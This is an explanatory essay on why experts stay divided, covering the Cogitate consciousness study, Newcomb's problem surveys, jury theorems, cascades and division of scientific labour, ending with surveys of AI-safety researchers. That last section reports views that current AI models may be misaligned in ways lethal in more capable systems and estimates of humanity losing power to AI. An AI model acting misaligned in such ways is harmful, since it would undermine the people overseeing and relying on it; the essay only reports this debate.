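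The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together and state in advance what would count against each side. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions, and researchers committed to neither theory ran the experiments. The group, called the Cogitate Consortium, published the results in *Nature* in 2025. The study's 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds while scanners, magnetic sensors or electrodes inside the skull recorded their brain activity.

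| Question | Workspace prediction | Integrated information prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | The prefrontal cortex must be included | The back of the brain is enough | The back revealed most; the prefrontal cortex revealed the kind of image but little about details such as its orientation |
| What happens while the image stays on the screen? | A prefrontal burst when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as it is visible | Some activity at the back lasted as long as the image; the second prefrontal burst was mostly missing |
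| Which areas become synchronised? | The prefrontal cortex and visual areas, briefly | Areas at the back, for as long as the image is visible | Some synchrony between frontal and visual areas; no lasting synchrony at the back |

Each theory had therefore failed a prediction that its supporters had called important, but none of the leading figures on either side gave up their theory. Supporters of integrated information theory suggested that the electrodes might have been too sparse to pick up the synchrony they expected. Supporters of the workspace theory suggested that participants may not have paid attention to when an image disappeared. They also objected that the experiment never compared images people saw with images they failed to notice, so the activity at the back of the brain might have had nothing to do with consciousness.

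These replies may be right, but they also show that a failed prediction need not change someone's mind much. Suppose a supporter is 80% sure of her theory, which is odds of 4 to 1, and thinks there is a 90% chance of finding no synchrony if the theory is false. If she thinks the electrodes would miss real synchrony half the time, finding none multiplies her odds by 0.5 ÷ 0.9, and she is still 69% sure. If she had accepted beforehand that they would miss it only 5% of the time, she would drop to 18%. The two sides had agreed on what to look for, but not firmly enough on how far to trust the instruments if they detected no synchrony.

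The predictions were also only loosely tied to the theories. In 2023, after the group had presented its first results, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. One of their complaints was that the experiments hadn't tested the theory's central claims. So the collaboration didn't calm the dispute, at least at first, but it left a public record of what each side expected and got wrong, which may help researchers who haven't yet taken a side.

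Kahneman, who promoted and practiced adversarial collaboration, joked that scientists seem to gain 15 IQ points when they have to explain away an unwelcome result. If the joke is partly true, greater intelligence would help both a theory's critics and its defenders, as it would in philosophy.

### How far feedback suffices

The physicist Max Planck wrote that new scientific truths gain acceptance because their opponents eventually die, and seldom because the opponents change their minds. But most geologists did change their minds about continental drift in the 1960s. In 1978 David Hull and two colleagues reported another counterexample from nineteenth-century Britain, where age explained less than a tenth of the variation in how readily scientists accepted evolution.

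Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested a related idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and compared their specialities with similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive. After a death, the scientist's co-authors published far less in the speciality. Other researchers published about 8% more, and their additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Many of these researchers had not worked on the subject before.

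Few of the dead scientists could have blocked rivals directly, for instance by editing journals or sitting on funding committees. Azoulay and his colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leader in the field. They also found that fewer newcomers entered fields where the leader's collaborators formed a close group or still controlled funding and publication.

The study measured who published and how often others cited them, so it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind or that the newcomers were right. But even in these experimental fields, which had plenty of data, one person's presence seems to have affected which questions others worked on. If nobody dares to run an experiment, it provides no feedback, so a leading scientist can delay the end of a dispute without rejecting any results.

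Feedback ended the dispute over continental drift because the magnetic stripes left opponents with no believable alternative, and because rejecting moving plates soon made research harder. A young geologist who rejected them in 1970 would have had trouble making sense of new data on earthquakes, volcanoes or the sea floor. This fits Collins's account, in which researchers drop an argument because they have more to gain from building on the result. A weaker version of this may affect economists, who agree more where the research literature is large.

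Mochizuki and the consciousness researchers have had less reason to yield. He can say that his critics misread him, they can say that their instruments were not sensitive enough, and all of them can keep their posts and collaborators. Better feedback would make it harder to resist. A complete proof in Lean would leave Mochizuki's critics very little room to dispute his result. The neuroscientists would have less room to blame their instruments if both sides agreed before an experiment on how often those instruments miss a real signal. Even then, a few experts would probably hold out, as Jeffreys did for more than twenty years, but they would no longer divide the field.

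## What a lasting split is evidence of

When experts give mutually exclusive answers, at most one group of them can be right. The share of experts who are right therefore can't exceed the share in the largest group, so we can put an upper bound on their reliability without knowing which answer is correct.

On Newcomb's problem, Bourget and Chalmers counted 418 philosophers who would take both boxes, 334 who would take one, and 323 who gave some other answer. The largest group makes up 39% of the 1,071 who answered, so at least 61% did not give the right answer. If the one-boxers are right, 69% did not. A few people endorsed more than one answer, but excluding them barely changes the two-boxers' share, which is 38.5% in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*.

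If each philosopher had an 80% chance of getting the problem right, independently of the others, about 857 of them would have given the same answer, and chance would rarely have changed that number by more than 30. The largest group was actually less than half that size. So either philosophers are much less than 80% reliable on this problem or their mistakes aren't independent.

Philosophers' judgments may well not be independent, because philosophers read the same papers, and one tempting but flawed argument could mislead hundreds of them at once. They could then be right about most questions and still do badly on this one. That explanation is less plausible when several questions are taken together. On the nine survey questions tabulated earlier, which range from the external world to normative ethics, the most popular answer drew an average of 53% of respondents. Even if that answer were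 always correct, the average philosopher would have got only about half of the nine questions right. This estimate doesn't cover the many claims that philosophers agree on and nobody polls.

### Undecided answers, leanings and missing facts

PhilPapers counts several answers as "other", including being undecided, rejecting both options, and thinking there is no fact of the matter. Splitting this group can't raise the bound, since the whole group is already smaller than the two-boxers. But an undecided philosopher hasn't made a mistake, so it is fairer to count only those who took a side. Two-boxers are 56% of these, which is still far below 80% and not much better than chance.

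Some of those who took a side only leaned towards their answer. If they had all been just 55% confident, their confidence would have been within the bound. But suppose half of them are 60% confident and the other half are 95% confident. Their average confidence is 77.5%, but at most 56% of them can be right, so their confidence exceeds their accuracy by at least 21 percentage points. The bound is therefore a much bigger problem for experts who are sure of their answers than for those who only lean towards them.

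A question may also have no determinate answer. The continuum hypothesis says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen proved that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither refute nor prove it. When Bourget and Chalmers asked philosophers whether it has a determinate truth value, 38% said yes and 29% said no. If the 29% are right, everyone who calls the hypothesis true or false is mistaken, and the upper bound on their reliability was too high. The answers to Bourget and Chalmers's question also exclude one another, so at most 38% of the philosophers can be right about whether the hypothesis has a determinate truth value.

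Newcomb's problem may have a different defect, which is that it's underspecified. According to *Newcomb's problem* on Kris Yotam's wiki, David Wolpert and Gregory Benford argue that it leaves out relevant details, and that people who fill them in differently end up with different problems. One-boxers and two-boxers could then both be right, and the bound wouldn't apply to them. But each side would still be mistaken in thinking that the other had given the wrong answer to the same problem.

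### Four explanations of a split

Experts may be divided because they lack the ability to find the answer, because they lack feedback that would show who is right, because they have different values, or because there is no fact to find. Disagreement due to different priors mostly falls under missing feedback, since a test on which the rival views predict different results would usually overcome those priors.

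The table compares these explanations using made-up numbers. Each starts with a probability of 25%, as if exactly one were true, although a real dispute can have several causes.

| Explanation | Chance of a split that lasts for decades | Probability after learning of the split | Chance that the same people agree where they have tests | Probability after learning both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability too low | 0.8 | 25% | 0.3 | 11% |
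| Feedback missing | 0.9 | 28% | 0.9 | 37% |
| Values differ | 0.8 | 25% | 0.7 | 26% |
| No fact to find | 0.7 | 22% | 0.8 | 26% |

A lasting split is likely under all four explanations, though not certain under any, because people who can't find an answer might all stay undecided, and people who argue about nothing might notice and stop. Learning of the split therefore changes no explanation's probability by more than about three percentage points. Someone who knows only that experts have disagreed for decades has learned almost nothing about why, and can't tell whether greater intelligence would help.

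The fact that the same people agree on questions they can test is more informative. If they disagreed only because they weren't clever enough, they would probably disagree about some of the tested questions too, so the probability of the ability explanation falls to 11%. Tested questions may be easier, but if we raise the likelihood of agreement under that explanation from 0.3 to 0.6, its probability falls only to 20%. Either way, this agreement does little to separate the other three explanations, since people with different values can agree about test results, and questions with no answer can't be tested.

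If agreement rises with ability among people who have the same feedback, that supports the ability explanation. If the same people agree more when their feedback improves, that supports the missing-feedback explanation and counts strongly against the view that there was no fact to find. The second pattern occurred in the dispute over continental drift.

The next table scores four groups of experts on these observations.

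| Group | Does agreement rise with ability when feedback is similar? | Does it rise with feedback when ability is similar? | Do the same people agree on tested questions and divide on untested ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | On a few questions | Little evidence | Yes, if proofs count as tests |
| Physicists | Not measured | Yes, on local realism | Yes |
| Economists | Measured only among the public, where it does | Probably | Partly, but values also differ |
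| Psychologists | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

Physics is the clearest case, because physicists who agree that experiments violate Bell's inequality disagree about what the violation means. Philosophers are also divided, but their preferences differ from those of physicists. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 22% of the philosophers who answered favoured hidden variables (the family that includes pilot-wave theory), 19% many worlds, 17% collapse and 13% an epistemic view. Only 7% of the physicists in the *Nature* survey chose pilot-wave theory. The two professions know the same experimental results but have different favourites, which suggests that training or taste has a large influence when there are no tests to settle the question.

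A proof is the closest thing philosophers have to a test. Kornblith points out in *Belief in the Face of Controversy* that experts in logic, probability and decision theory begin with unreliable intuitions and converge as the theory develops. In the late nineteenth century, some logic textbooks still defended the gambler's fallacy, the idea that tails is more likely after a run of heads. No competent logician would defend it now. When Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms of the usual kind can settle every question in arithmetic, mathematicians soon accepted the result. Philosophers who accept Gödel's theorem still disagree about free will, although they bring the same intelligence to both.

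Newcomb's problem fits this pattern less well. Kornblith sees a consensus emerging for taking both boxes. He relies on a report by the philosopher Thomas Kelly that opinion had shifted since 1969, when Nozick found decision theorists about evenly divided. The survey supports a consensus among decision theorists, nearly three-quarters of whom would take both boxes, but not among philosophers in general, whose views hardly changed between 2009 and 2020. Nozick was reporting only an impression, so the shift among decision theorists may not be real. If it is, it happened without a decisive proof or experiment.

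Economists agree more where the research literature is large, which is consistent with the idea that disagreement lasts where feedback is missing, but their views on policy also follow their values. There is almost no evidence either way for psychologists, because the survey of their temperaments didn't sort the disputed themes by how easy they were to test.

Missing feedback is therefore the best-supported explanation for disagreement among physicists. Explaining the disagreement among economists seems to require both missing feedback and differing values. For philosophers, the evidence hardly distinguishes between missing feedback and there being no fact to find. Limited ability has little support as an explanation in any of the four groups, but hardly anyone has tested it on experts, and experts vary so little in ability that only a strong effect would show.

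### Whether ability can replace feedback

A defender of the ability explanation can reply that ability and feedback are substitutes. A more able person may need less data to reach the right answer, as Einstein did with general relativity. A field that seems to lack feedback may therefore only lack people who can make full use of the feedback it has.

The reply is correct up to a point. Suppose a researcher starts out undecided between two theories and will commit herself once her odds reach 100 to 1. If each experiment multiplies her odds by k, the number of experiments she needs is

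n = log 100 / log k

Starting from even odds, a researcher whose odds rise by a factor of 1.2 with each experiment needs 26 experiments to reach 100 to 1. A colleague who notices more in the same results, and whose odds double each time, needs only seven. After ten experiments, the first researcher's odds are about 6 to 1 and her colleague's are over 1,000 to 1. A profession of researchers like her could therefore still be arguing when researchers like her colleague would have agreed.

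But nobody can extract more information from a result than it contains. When two theories predict the same results, k is 1 for everyone, log k is zero, and no number of experiments is enough. This is true of most interpretations of quantum mechanics, and of Anna and Clara's dispute over the retraining scheme.

Ability can also help by producing new feedback. Einstein published his best-known objection to quantum mechanics in 1935, but Bell didn't work out how to test local realism until 1964. Much of that delay was because nobody had thought of the test, so a cleverer generation of physicists might have devised it decades earlier. This is the best point in the reply's favour. Physicists' agreement on tested questions shows how they respond to the tests they have, but not how many more tests abler people would invent. Those people would still have to carry out the tests, which took decades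 in the case of Bell's.

The history of continental drift is a reason for caution about the idea that abler scientists need less evidence to reach the right answer. Du Toit and Holmes were good geologists who supported drift early, but du Toit had seen more of the evidence than most, and Jeffreys, who opposed them, was also an outstanding scientist.

Greater ability can make up for missing feedback when the existing data favour one theory, or when somebody could devise a new test. It can't when the rival views predict the same results for every possible test. It also wouldn't remove a difference in ultimate values. If there is no fact to find, more able people could at most agree that there isn't one.

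### What to do when equals disagree

An expert in a divided field has to decide how confident to be while the dispute continues. Philosophers discuss this in terms of epistemic peers, people who are equally intelligent and well informed and have thought about a question equally carefully.

David Christensen's standard example is a restaurant bill. Two friends, both good at mental arithmetic, work out each person's share and get different amounts. Neither has any special reason to think the other made the mistake, so both should stop being confident and check. If each normally gets such sums right 95% of the time, each should now put the chance of being right at slightly under 50%, because the other is just as likely to be right and both may be wrong. In another version, one diner gets a different answer from 17 equally reliable companions who all agree, and he should conclude that the mistake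 is his.

Christensen holds the conciliatory view that disagreement with a peer is a reason to be less confident. Adam Elga defends a strong version, the equal weight view, on which a peer's opinion counts for as much as one's own. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which presents Jonathan Matheson's defence of the equal weight view, says the two peers should "split the difference".

In a 2005 paper, Kelly defended the opposite, steadfast position. He argued that the evidence consists of the arguments, and that the number of people they have convinced adds nothing. He imagines a tyrant who has killed everyone who would have disagreed with some claim. The killings don't change the strength of the arguments, so the disagreement wouldn't have mattered had those people lived. Similarly, a student of Newcomb's problem who lives among one-boxers has the same arguments as a student in a world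 where opinion is divided, and Kelly very much doubts that the two should reach different conclusions. He later accepted that a peer's opinion is some evidence, but still denied that it must always count as much as one's own.

Kornblith answers that the friends in the restaurant have exchanged no arguments, yet each has good reason to doubt the sum. When people do exchange arguments, they disagree about how good the arguments are, and they are peers at judging that too. He also denies that the student should ignore what others think. Fashion experts agree about the width of lapels, but they could easily have agreed on another width, so their consensus isn't evidence of anything. Mathematicians could hardly have read Gödel's proof and agreed that it was wrong unless they had been far less competent than they are. Their agreement that it is correct is therefore evidence even for someone who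 has read it.

The steadfast view appeals most to an expert who thinks her opponent has misjudged the arguments, but she then no longer regards him as a peer on this question. She needs a reason to rank him lower that doesn't depend on her being right about it. Kornblith's example is learning that kidnappers had forced some of the experts to say what they said. Bias can also be such a reason, but an expert can't infer that her opponents are biased merely from their disagreement with her.

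Elga thinks people who accept the equal weight view can still keep many of their controversial beliefs. He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and about many related moral and political questions. Ann can't assume her own conclusions when she judges Beth's reliability, so she must set all those questions aside. Elga thinks this leaves her too little to form a definite opinion of how reliable Beth is, so she needn't count Beth as a peer. Members of opposing camps are in a similar position, because a camp forms around several linked questions. If Elga is right, camps can last a long time even among people who are willing to defer to their equals, since each side will mainly count its own members as equals.

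Kornblith objects that Ann and Beth still agree about a great deal, such as what counts as cruelty or dishonesty, and respect each other for it. He contrasts Beth with Zena, a murderous sociopath who shares almost none of Ann's moral views and whom Ann can rightly ignore. Most academic disputes look more like Ann's dispute with Beth. Rival epistemologists, for example, agree about which positions deserve to be taken seriously and what would count against them.

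Kornblith argues that a philosopher who finds her peers evenly divided should suspend judgement if philosophers are reliable, and also if they are unreliable, since her opinion is then no better than theirs. He exempts formal fields like logic but applies this to most of philosophy, including the theory of justification he has defended for years. He thinks philosophers should go on working out their views but admit that they aren't justified in believing them.

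Many philosophers would dispute Kornblith's premise that their subject has no record of steady progress. In the 2020 survey, 42% said philosophy has made a lot of progress and 47% said a little. Most also said there is a lot of philosophical knowledge. By his own standard, Kornblith should therefore not be very confident about how unreliable philosophers are. Conciliatory views have the same problem. Peers disagree about them, so anyone who holds one ought to become less sure of it.

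A philosopher who keeps her view despite the split may be rational, but that wouldn't make her more likely to be correct. In the survey, 70% of respondents thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, and 19% denied it. Even if the majority is right, the upper bound limits how many experts can be correct, however rational they all are.

*Are Philosophers Absurd?* suggests looking for progress in small research communities instead of the whole profession, which would give outsiders more reason to trust specialists. This approach works best when only one community claims expertise on the question. Among philosophers who gave a definite answer on why the constants of nature permit life, 74% of specialists in religion said design, compared with 13% of the other philosophers. An outsider would need an independent reason to defer to the specialists in religion rather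 than, say, philosophers of physics.

A person also needs some competence in a subject to be justified in holding firm. *Persistent disagreement* in the magazine Seminar describes two people who know almost no economics and argue about whether Liberia's use of the US dollar weakens it. They are peers, but neither has a good reason for their view, and both should drop the matter.

For people above that level, Everett (2015), in *Peer Disagreement and Two Principles of Rational Belief*, separates two aims that people in the debate often confuse. One is to believe what is most probable given everything one knows, including what one's peers think. The other is to base one's beliefs only on objective evidence and argument, even if this makes them less likely to be true. An economist convinced that a retraining scheme works can pursue the second aim in her research, where somebody has to develop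 the case for it. When a minister asks her whether to pay for the scheme, she should pursue the first and tell him that about half of her equally qualified colleagues think it doesn't work.

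## Why agreement is not the same as being right

In 1774 almost every chemist in Europe believed that burning materials give off a substance called phlogiston. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, considers the theory dead by 1804, when chemists had accepted Antoine Lavoisier's view that burning materials combine with oxygen. A poll in either year would have shown pairwise disagreement close to zero, although the chemists were wrong in 1774 and right in 1804.

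| | Somebody is right | Nobody is right |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree | Chemists after 1804, on burning | Doctors from the 1950s to the early 1980s, who thought bacteria did not cause stomach ulcers |
| Experts are divided | Astronomers in 1920, when one camp held that spiral nebulae were separate galaxies | Plant chemists around 1900, on how plants make sugar |

The doctors changed their minds about ulcers after Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium that turned out to be the major cause. The plant chemists had two models of photosynthesis, Justus von Liebig's from 1843 and Adolf Baeyer's from 1870. Michelini and Osorio (2025), in *Can Scientific Communities Benefit from a Diversity of Standards?*, report that scientists valued both until the 1920s. Biochemists later found that plants follow neither model. Liebig wanted better crops and Baeyer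 wanted to explain the role of formaldehyde, so their followers disagreed less directly than the astronomers did.

The upper bound on reliability is very informative about a divided field but not about experts who all agree, because it is then 100% whether they are right or wrong.

### How much a majority proves

The best argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose a group has to choose between two answers, each member is right with the same probability p above one half, and their mistakes are independent. The larger the group, the more likely the majority is to be right, and the probability approaches 1. For 101 people who are each right with probability 0.6, it is the sum

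P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 51 to 101

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 101. This comes to about 0.979, so a crowd of mediocre judges is right 98% of the time.

Experts' mistakes are seldom independent, since even people who vote in secret have usually seen the same evidence and learnt the same methods, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out. To see how much this matters, suppose that a fraction c of the time all 101 follow one common signal, such as a textbook argument, which is also right with probability 0.6. The rest of the time they judge independently. Then

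chance that the majority is right = c × 0.6 + (1 − c) × 0.979

The majority is right 79% of the time if c is 0.5, but only 68% of the time if c is 0.8, which is not much better than asking one person. Adding people barely helps. Even with a million experts, the majority would be right 80% of the time if c is 0.5.

In this model, a split vote can be better evidence than a unanimous one. If 61 people give one answer and 40 the other, they can't have been following a common signal. Each vote for an answer multiplies the odds that it is right by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and each vote against it divides them by 1.5. The majority of 21 therefore makes the odds 1.5²¹, or about 5,000 to 1. If all 101 agree, they almost certainly followed the signal, and they have a 60% chance of being right.

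Unanimous experts may share something much better than a 60% signal, such as a proof. The value of their agreement then depends on the quality of what they share, and hardly at all on how many of them there are. The Encyclopedia describes a version of the theorem in which the evidence on some problems is misleading. Suppose each expert is right 70% of the time on four out of five problems, and 40% of the time on the rest. A very large group will get nearly all of the first kind right and nearly all of the second kind wrong, so its accuracy levels off at 80%. Discussion doesn't remove this limit, because even ideal reasoners who exchange opinions, as in Aumann's theorem, can agree on whatever their misleading evidence suggests.

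### How experts come to agree without evidence

Deference can produce unanimity even among people who reason well. Suppose experts announce their opinions one after another, and each has private evidence that is right 60% of the time. If the first two say yes, the third should say yes even if her own evidence says no, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Her answer then tells the fourth expert nothing, so he is in the same position, and so is everyone after him. If the first two disagree, their answers cancel out and the next two start afresh. The group ends up agreeing on the right answer with probability

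0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.69

Experts can agree and still be wrong if they answer in turn and the later ones copy the earlier ones instead of relying on their own evidence. Economists call this an information cascade. In a simple model with two possible answers, if each expert's own evidence is right 80% of the time, the group settles on the right answer about 94% of the time. Abler experts would raise that figure because their evidence would be right more often, but adding experts would not, because the extra ones would copy the answer the group had already settled on.

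A field can also become more united without anyone changing their mind. If half of all students find a doctrine plausible, and those students are three times as likely to specialise in it, 75% of specialists will believe it before they have read any papers. Philosophy of religion may be an example. Agreement can also rise because dissenters leave at a higher rate, for instance when they struggle to get jobs. If a field that splits 60/40 loses a tenth of its majority and half of its dissenters over twenty years, the majority's share rises to 73%, and the chance that two randomly chosen members disagree falls from 48% to 39%.

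Career incentives can discourage scientists from correcting a mistake that everyone has accepted. Scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever made it first, a custom known as the priority rule. Felipe Romero argues in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) that the rule systematically discourages replication. A researcher who repeats a famous experiment can expect little reward, so a false result may go unchallenged while students learn it as fact.

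### Telling informed agreement from the rest

Agreement among experts is stronger evidence that they are right when they reached the answer by independent routes. Around 1910 the physicist Jean Perrin collected estimates of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance, from more than a dozen phenomena, including the jiggling of particles in water, the blue of the sky and radioactive decay. The estimates all fell between about 6 and 7.5 × 10²³. An error in the theory of the sky's colour would be unlikely to reappear in measurements of radioactivity. By contrast, a hundred pathologists who use the same unsuitable stain on stomach tissue provide little more evidence than one.

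Another sign is a prediction that could easily have failed. When Augustin Fresnel entered his wave theory of light for a French Academy prize in 1818, one of the judges, Siméon Poisson, rejected the theory. He worked out that it implied a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow, which seemed absurd. François Arago did the experiment and saw the spot.

Agreement is also stronger evidence when it includes people who would have preferred a different answer. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds, reviewed cancer research for the company and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer, even though the company had good reason to hope for the opposite conclusion.

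By these signs, the agreement among decision theorists on taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is weak evidence that they are right. They may be right, but they know the same few arguments, and no failed prediction could show that they were wrong.

Experts can also have respectable evidence and still be wrong, as doctors were about the cause of peptic ulcers. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) describes why they doubted that bacteria caused ulcers. Early claims to have found the responsible microbe had failed to replicate, and surgeons could treat ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion. But reducing acid can treat an ulcer even if acid wasn't the original cause, and by the late 1970s specialists were reporting that ulcers returned when patients stopped taking antacids.

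### What a field gains by dividing its effort

Kitcher imagines that the evidence favoured phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49 until noon on 23 April 1787, when an experiment by Lavoisier reversed the figures. If every chemist always worked on the better-supported theory, all would have changed sides as soon as they heard the result. Each would have acted reasonably, but the community would have put all its effort into a theory that was barely ahead.

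He works out the best division for a simpler case, in which N chemists want to find the structure of a molecule and can use either of two methods. If n chemists use a method, its chance of success is

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the chance with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly extra people help. Kitcher assumes that at most one method will work. The chance that somebody finds the structure is then highest when the number using the better method is

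n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) ÷ 2k

With 100 chemists, k = 0.05, p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.3, the formula gives a best split of 57 chemists on the better method and 43 on the worse one. Their combined chance of success is then 83%, compared with 60% if all 100 used the better method. With only ten chemists, though, all should use the better method. The same can be true of a larger field if a method needs a critical mass of people before it produces much.

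Kitcher is defending a division of work, which doesn't require the chemists to disagree. All 100 could accept the same probabilities and still split between the methods. But it is hard to get anyone to volunteer for the worse method. Disagreement is one solution, since people who stubbornly believe in that method will work on it without being persuaded. Kitcher thinks it was probably good that Joseph Priestley and a few others gave phlogiston every last chance.

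Ambition can also keep researchers from all choosing the same method. Michael Strevens argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that the priority rule, which gives credit to whoever makes a discovery first, helps society allocate effort among research programmes. In the example above, a chemist has about a 0.6% chance of getting the credit if she joins 99 others on the better method, but about 1.5% if she works alone on the worse one. If every chemist chooses the method that gives her the better chance of credit, roughly 72 work on the better method and 28 on the worse. The chance of success is then 81%, close to the best possible.

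This result assumes that chemists know how promising each method is and how many others are using it, which real scientists can only guess. According to Michael Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, he and Ryan Muldoon have argued that slightly weakening two key assumptions of Kitcher's and Strevens's models changes how the models behave. They proposed their own model, in which scientists explore an unknown landscape of research approaches. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, found errors in this model and concluded that Weisberg and Muldoon had not shown any epistemic reason to divide labour. Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, extended the same approach and found that diversity helps only when the problems are hard enough.

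Kitcher also assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer once somebody has found it. If they couldn't, the two groups of chemists could each announce a different structure, and the division of labour that helped them search would end in a dispute.

### Networks that settle too early

Zollman (2007) used computer simulations to study whether scientists can share too much information. In a medical version of his model, doctors know that an old drug works half the time. They are unsure whether a new one works 50.1% or 49.9% of the time, and the true rate is 50.1%. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief in the new drug. In every round, each doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug they think is better, then uses Bayes' rule to update on their own results and those of their neighbours in the network.

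The risk is that all the doctors go back to the old drug. They would then get no more data on the new one and would never discover their mistake. Suppose one doctor tries the new drug and only 480 patients recover, which is a result as bad as about one batch in ten. This multiplies the odds on the new drug by

(0.501 ÷ 0.499)^(480 − 520) = 0.85

That is enough to make anyone who was less than 54% confident in the new drug give it up, unless better results arrive in the same round. In a fully connected network every doctor sees the bad batch, but in a ring each doctor hears only from two neighbours, so most carry on testing the drug. Zollman found that sparser networks were more likely to end with the right belief but took longer to get there.

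*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with other settings, at least 10,000 times for each. With ten doctors, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. It also shrank when there were more doctors or larger batches. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates, the full network found the better drug in 99.12% of runs and the ring in all of them, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the full network.

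Restricting communication therefore helps only when learning is very difficult, and Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies even then. Scientists could demand more data before they drop a theory, or some could keep testing the option that looks worse. In Zollman's 2010 version of the model, stubborn scientists can likewise protect a field from settling too early, but if they are also poorly connected, they may never agree. Disagreement helps when it lasts for a while and then ends, which Paul Smaldino and colleagues present as a general principle in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*.

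The case for keeping scientists apart is weaker still if they judge theories by different standards. In Michelini and Osorio's simulations, such scientists did best when they shared every approach they had tried, including those they thought worthless, because an approach that one scientist had rejected sometimes suited another's aims.

Good historical examples of too much communication are also hard to find. One that philosophers have often cited, a 1954 study by the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer, did not cause the consensus attributed to it. Palmer examined 1,180 people with an unsuitable method and found no bacteria in their stomachs. In the usual account, his result spread so widely that everyone stopped looking. But Radomski and colleagues searched the English-language literature from the decade before his study and found that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial hypothesis.

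### When one decision has to serve everyone

Dividing researchers among competing approaches is useful because everybody benefits from a single success, while the failures waste only time and money. A government that must choose one vaccine for a whole country or one height for a dam can't benefit in the same way, because even if its experts are split 60% to 40%, it can't try both options.

Whether a decision should wait for more research depends on how much harm the delay would do. Suppose the right choice would save 1,000 more lives than the wrong one, and another round of research would raise the chance of choosing correctly from 60% to 70%. The research would then save 100 lives on average. If 30 people die for each month of delay, it has to finish within about three months. If experts are still divided after that, waiting longer for them to agree would do more harm than settling the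 argument could prevent.

Disagreement is most dangerous when any one group can take an action that affects everyone. If ten laboratories independently consider releasing something harmful, and each has a 90% chance of recognising the danger, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. In 1997 New Zealand's government refused permission to import a virus that kills rabbits. Some farmers disagreed, smuggled it in and spread it across their land, and the government could not get rid of it.

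## How alignment and AI-risk researchers disagree

Releasing a powerful AI system is another action one group can take that could affect everyone. People who study the danger disagree about how hard such systems are to align, how soon they will exceed human abilities, and what companies and governments should do. They also belong to different professions, and a headline about "AI experts" could refer to any of them. Alignment researchers work on the problem directly, but most machine-learning researchers don't. Professional forecasters have good records of prediction but usually no technical training in AI.

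### What each group expects

In February 2026, 59 people who lead or shape work on AI safety and other threats to humanity's survival answered a survey before an invitation-only summit. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 was 25%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 14% to 50%. They agreed more about when AI would have an even chance of being able to automate over 90% of the jobs of 2025, with half of them choosing a year between 2031 and 2036.

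They were also divided over how hard alignment is. In memos for the summit, some wrote that researchers had largely brought the worrying signs in current models under control. Others thought current models are misaligned in ways that would be lethal in more capable ones. They also disagreed about whether having AI systems do the alignment research is a strategy or only a hope. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop) reports that most of the roughly 125 alignment researchers in an earlier survey doubted the field was on track to solve alignment before AI reached human level. Alignment researchers therefore seem to agree that the problem is unsolved, but they disagree about how far away a solution is.

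The summit survey probably understates the disagreement. Critics pointed out that most guests came from one intellectual circle, and people who think AI poses little danger rarely attend such meetings.

The main source on the views of machine-learning researchers in general is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to almost 20,000 addresses of people who had published at leading venues, and about 10% replied. The answers date from December 2024, 21 months before publication. AI Impacts thinks the sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

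The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026.

| Group | When they answered | Event | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
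| AI-safety leaders at the summit | February 2026 | AI can automate over 90% of 2025 jobs | 2033 |
| Machine-learning researchers | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Machine-learning researchers | December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |
| Experts on the forecasting panel | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms top professionals in all non-physical work | 2050 |
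| Superforecasters on the panel | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047 |

The panel's dates assume that the event happens before 2100, to which the median member of each group gave an 80% chance.

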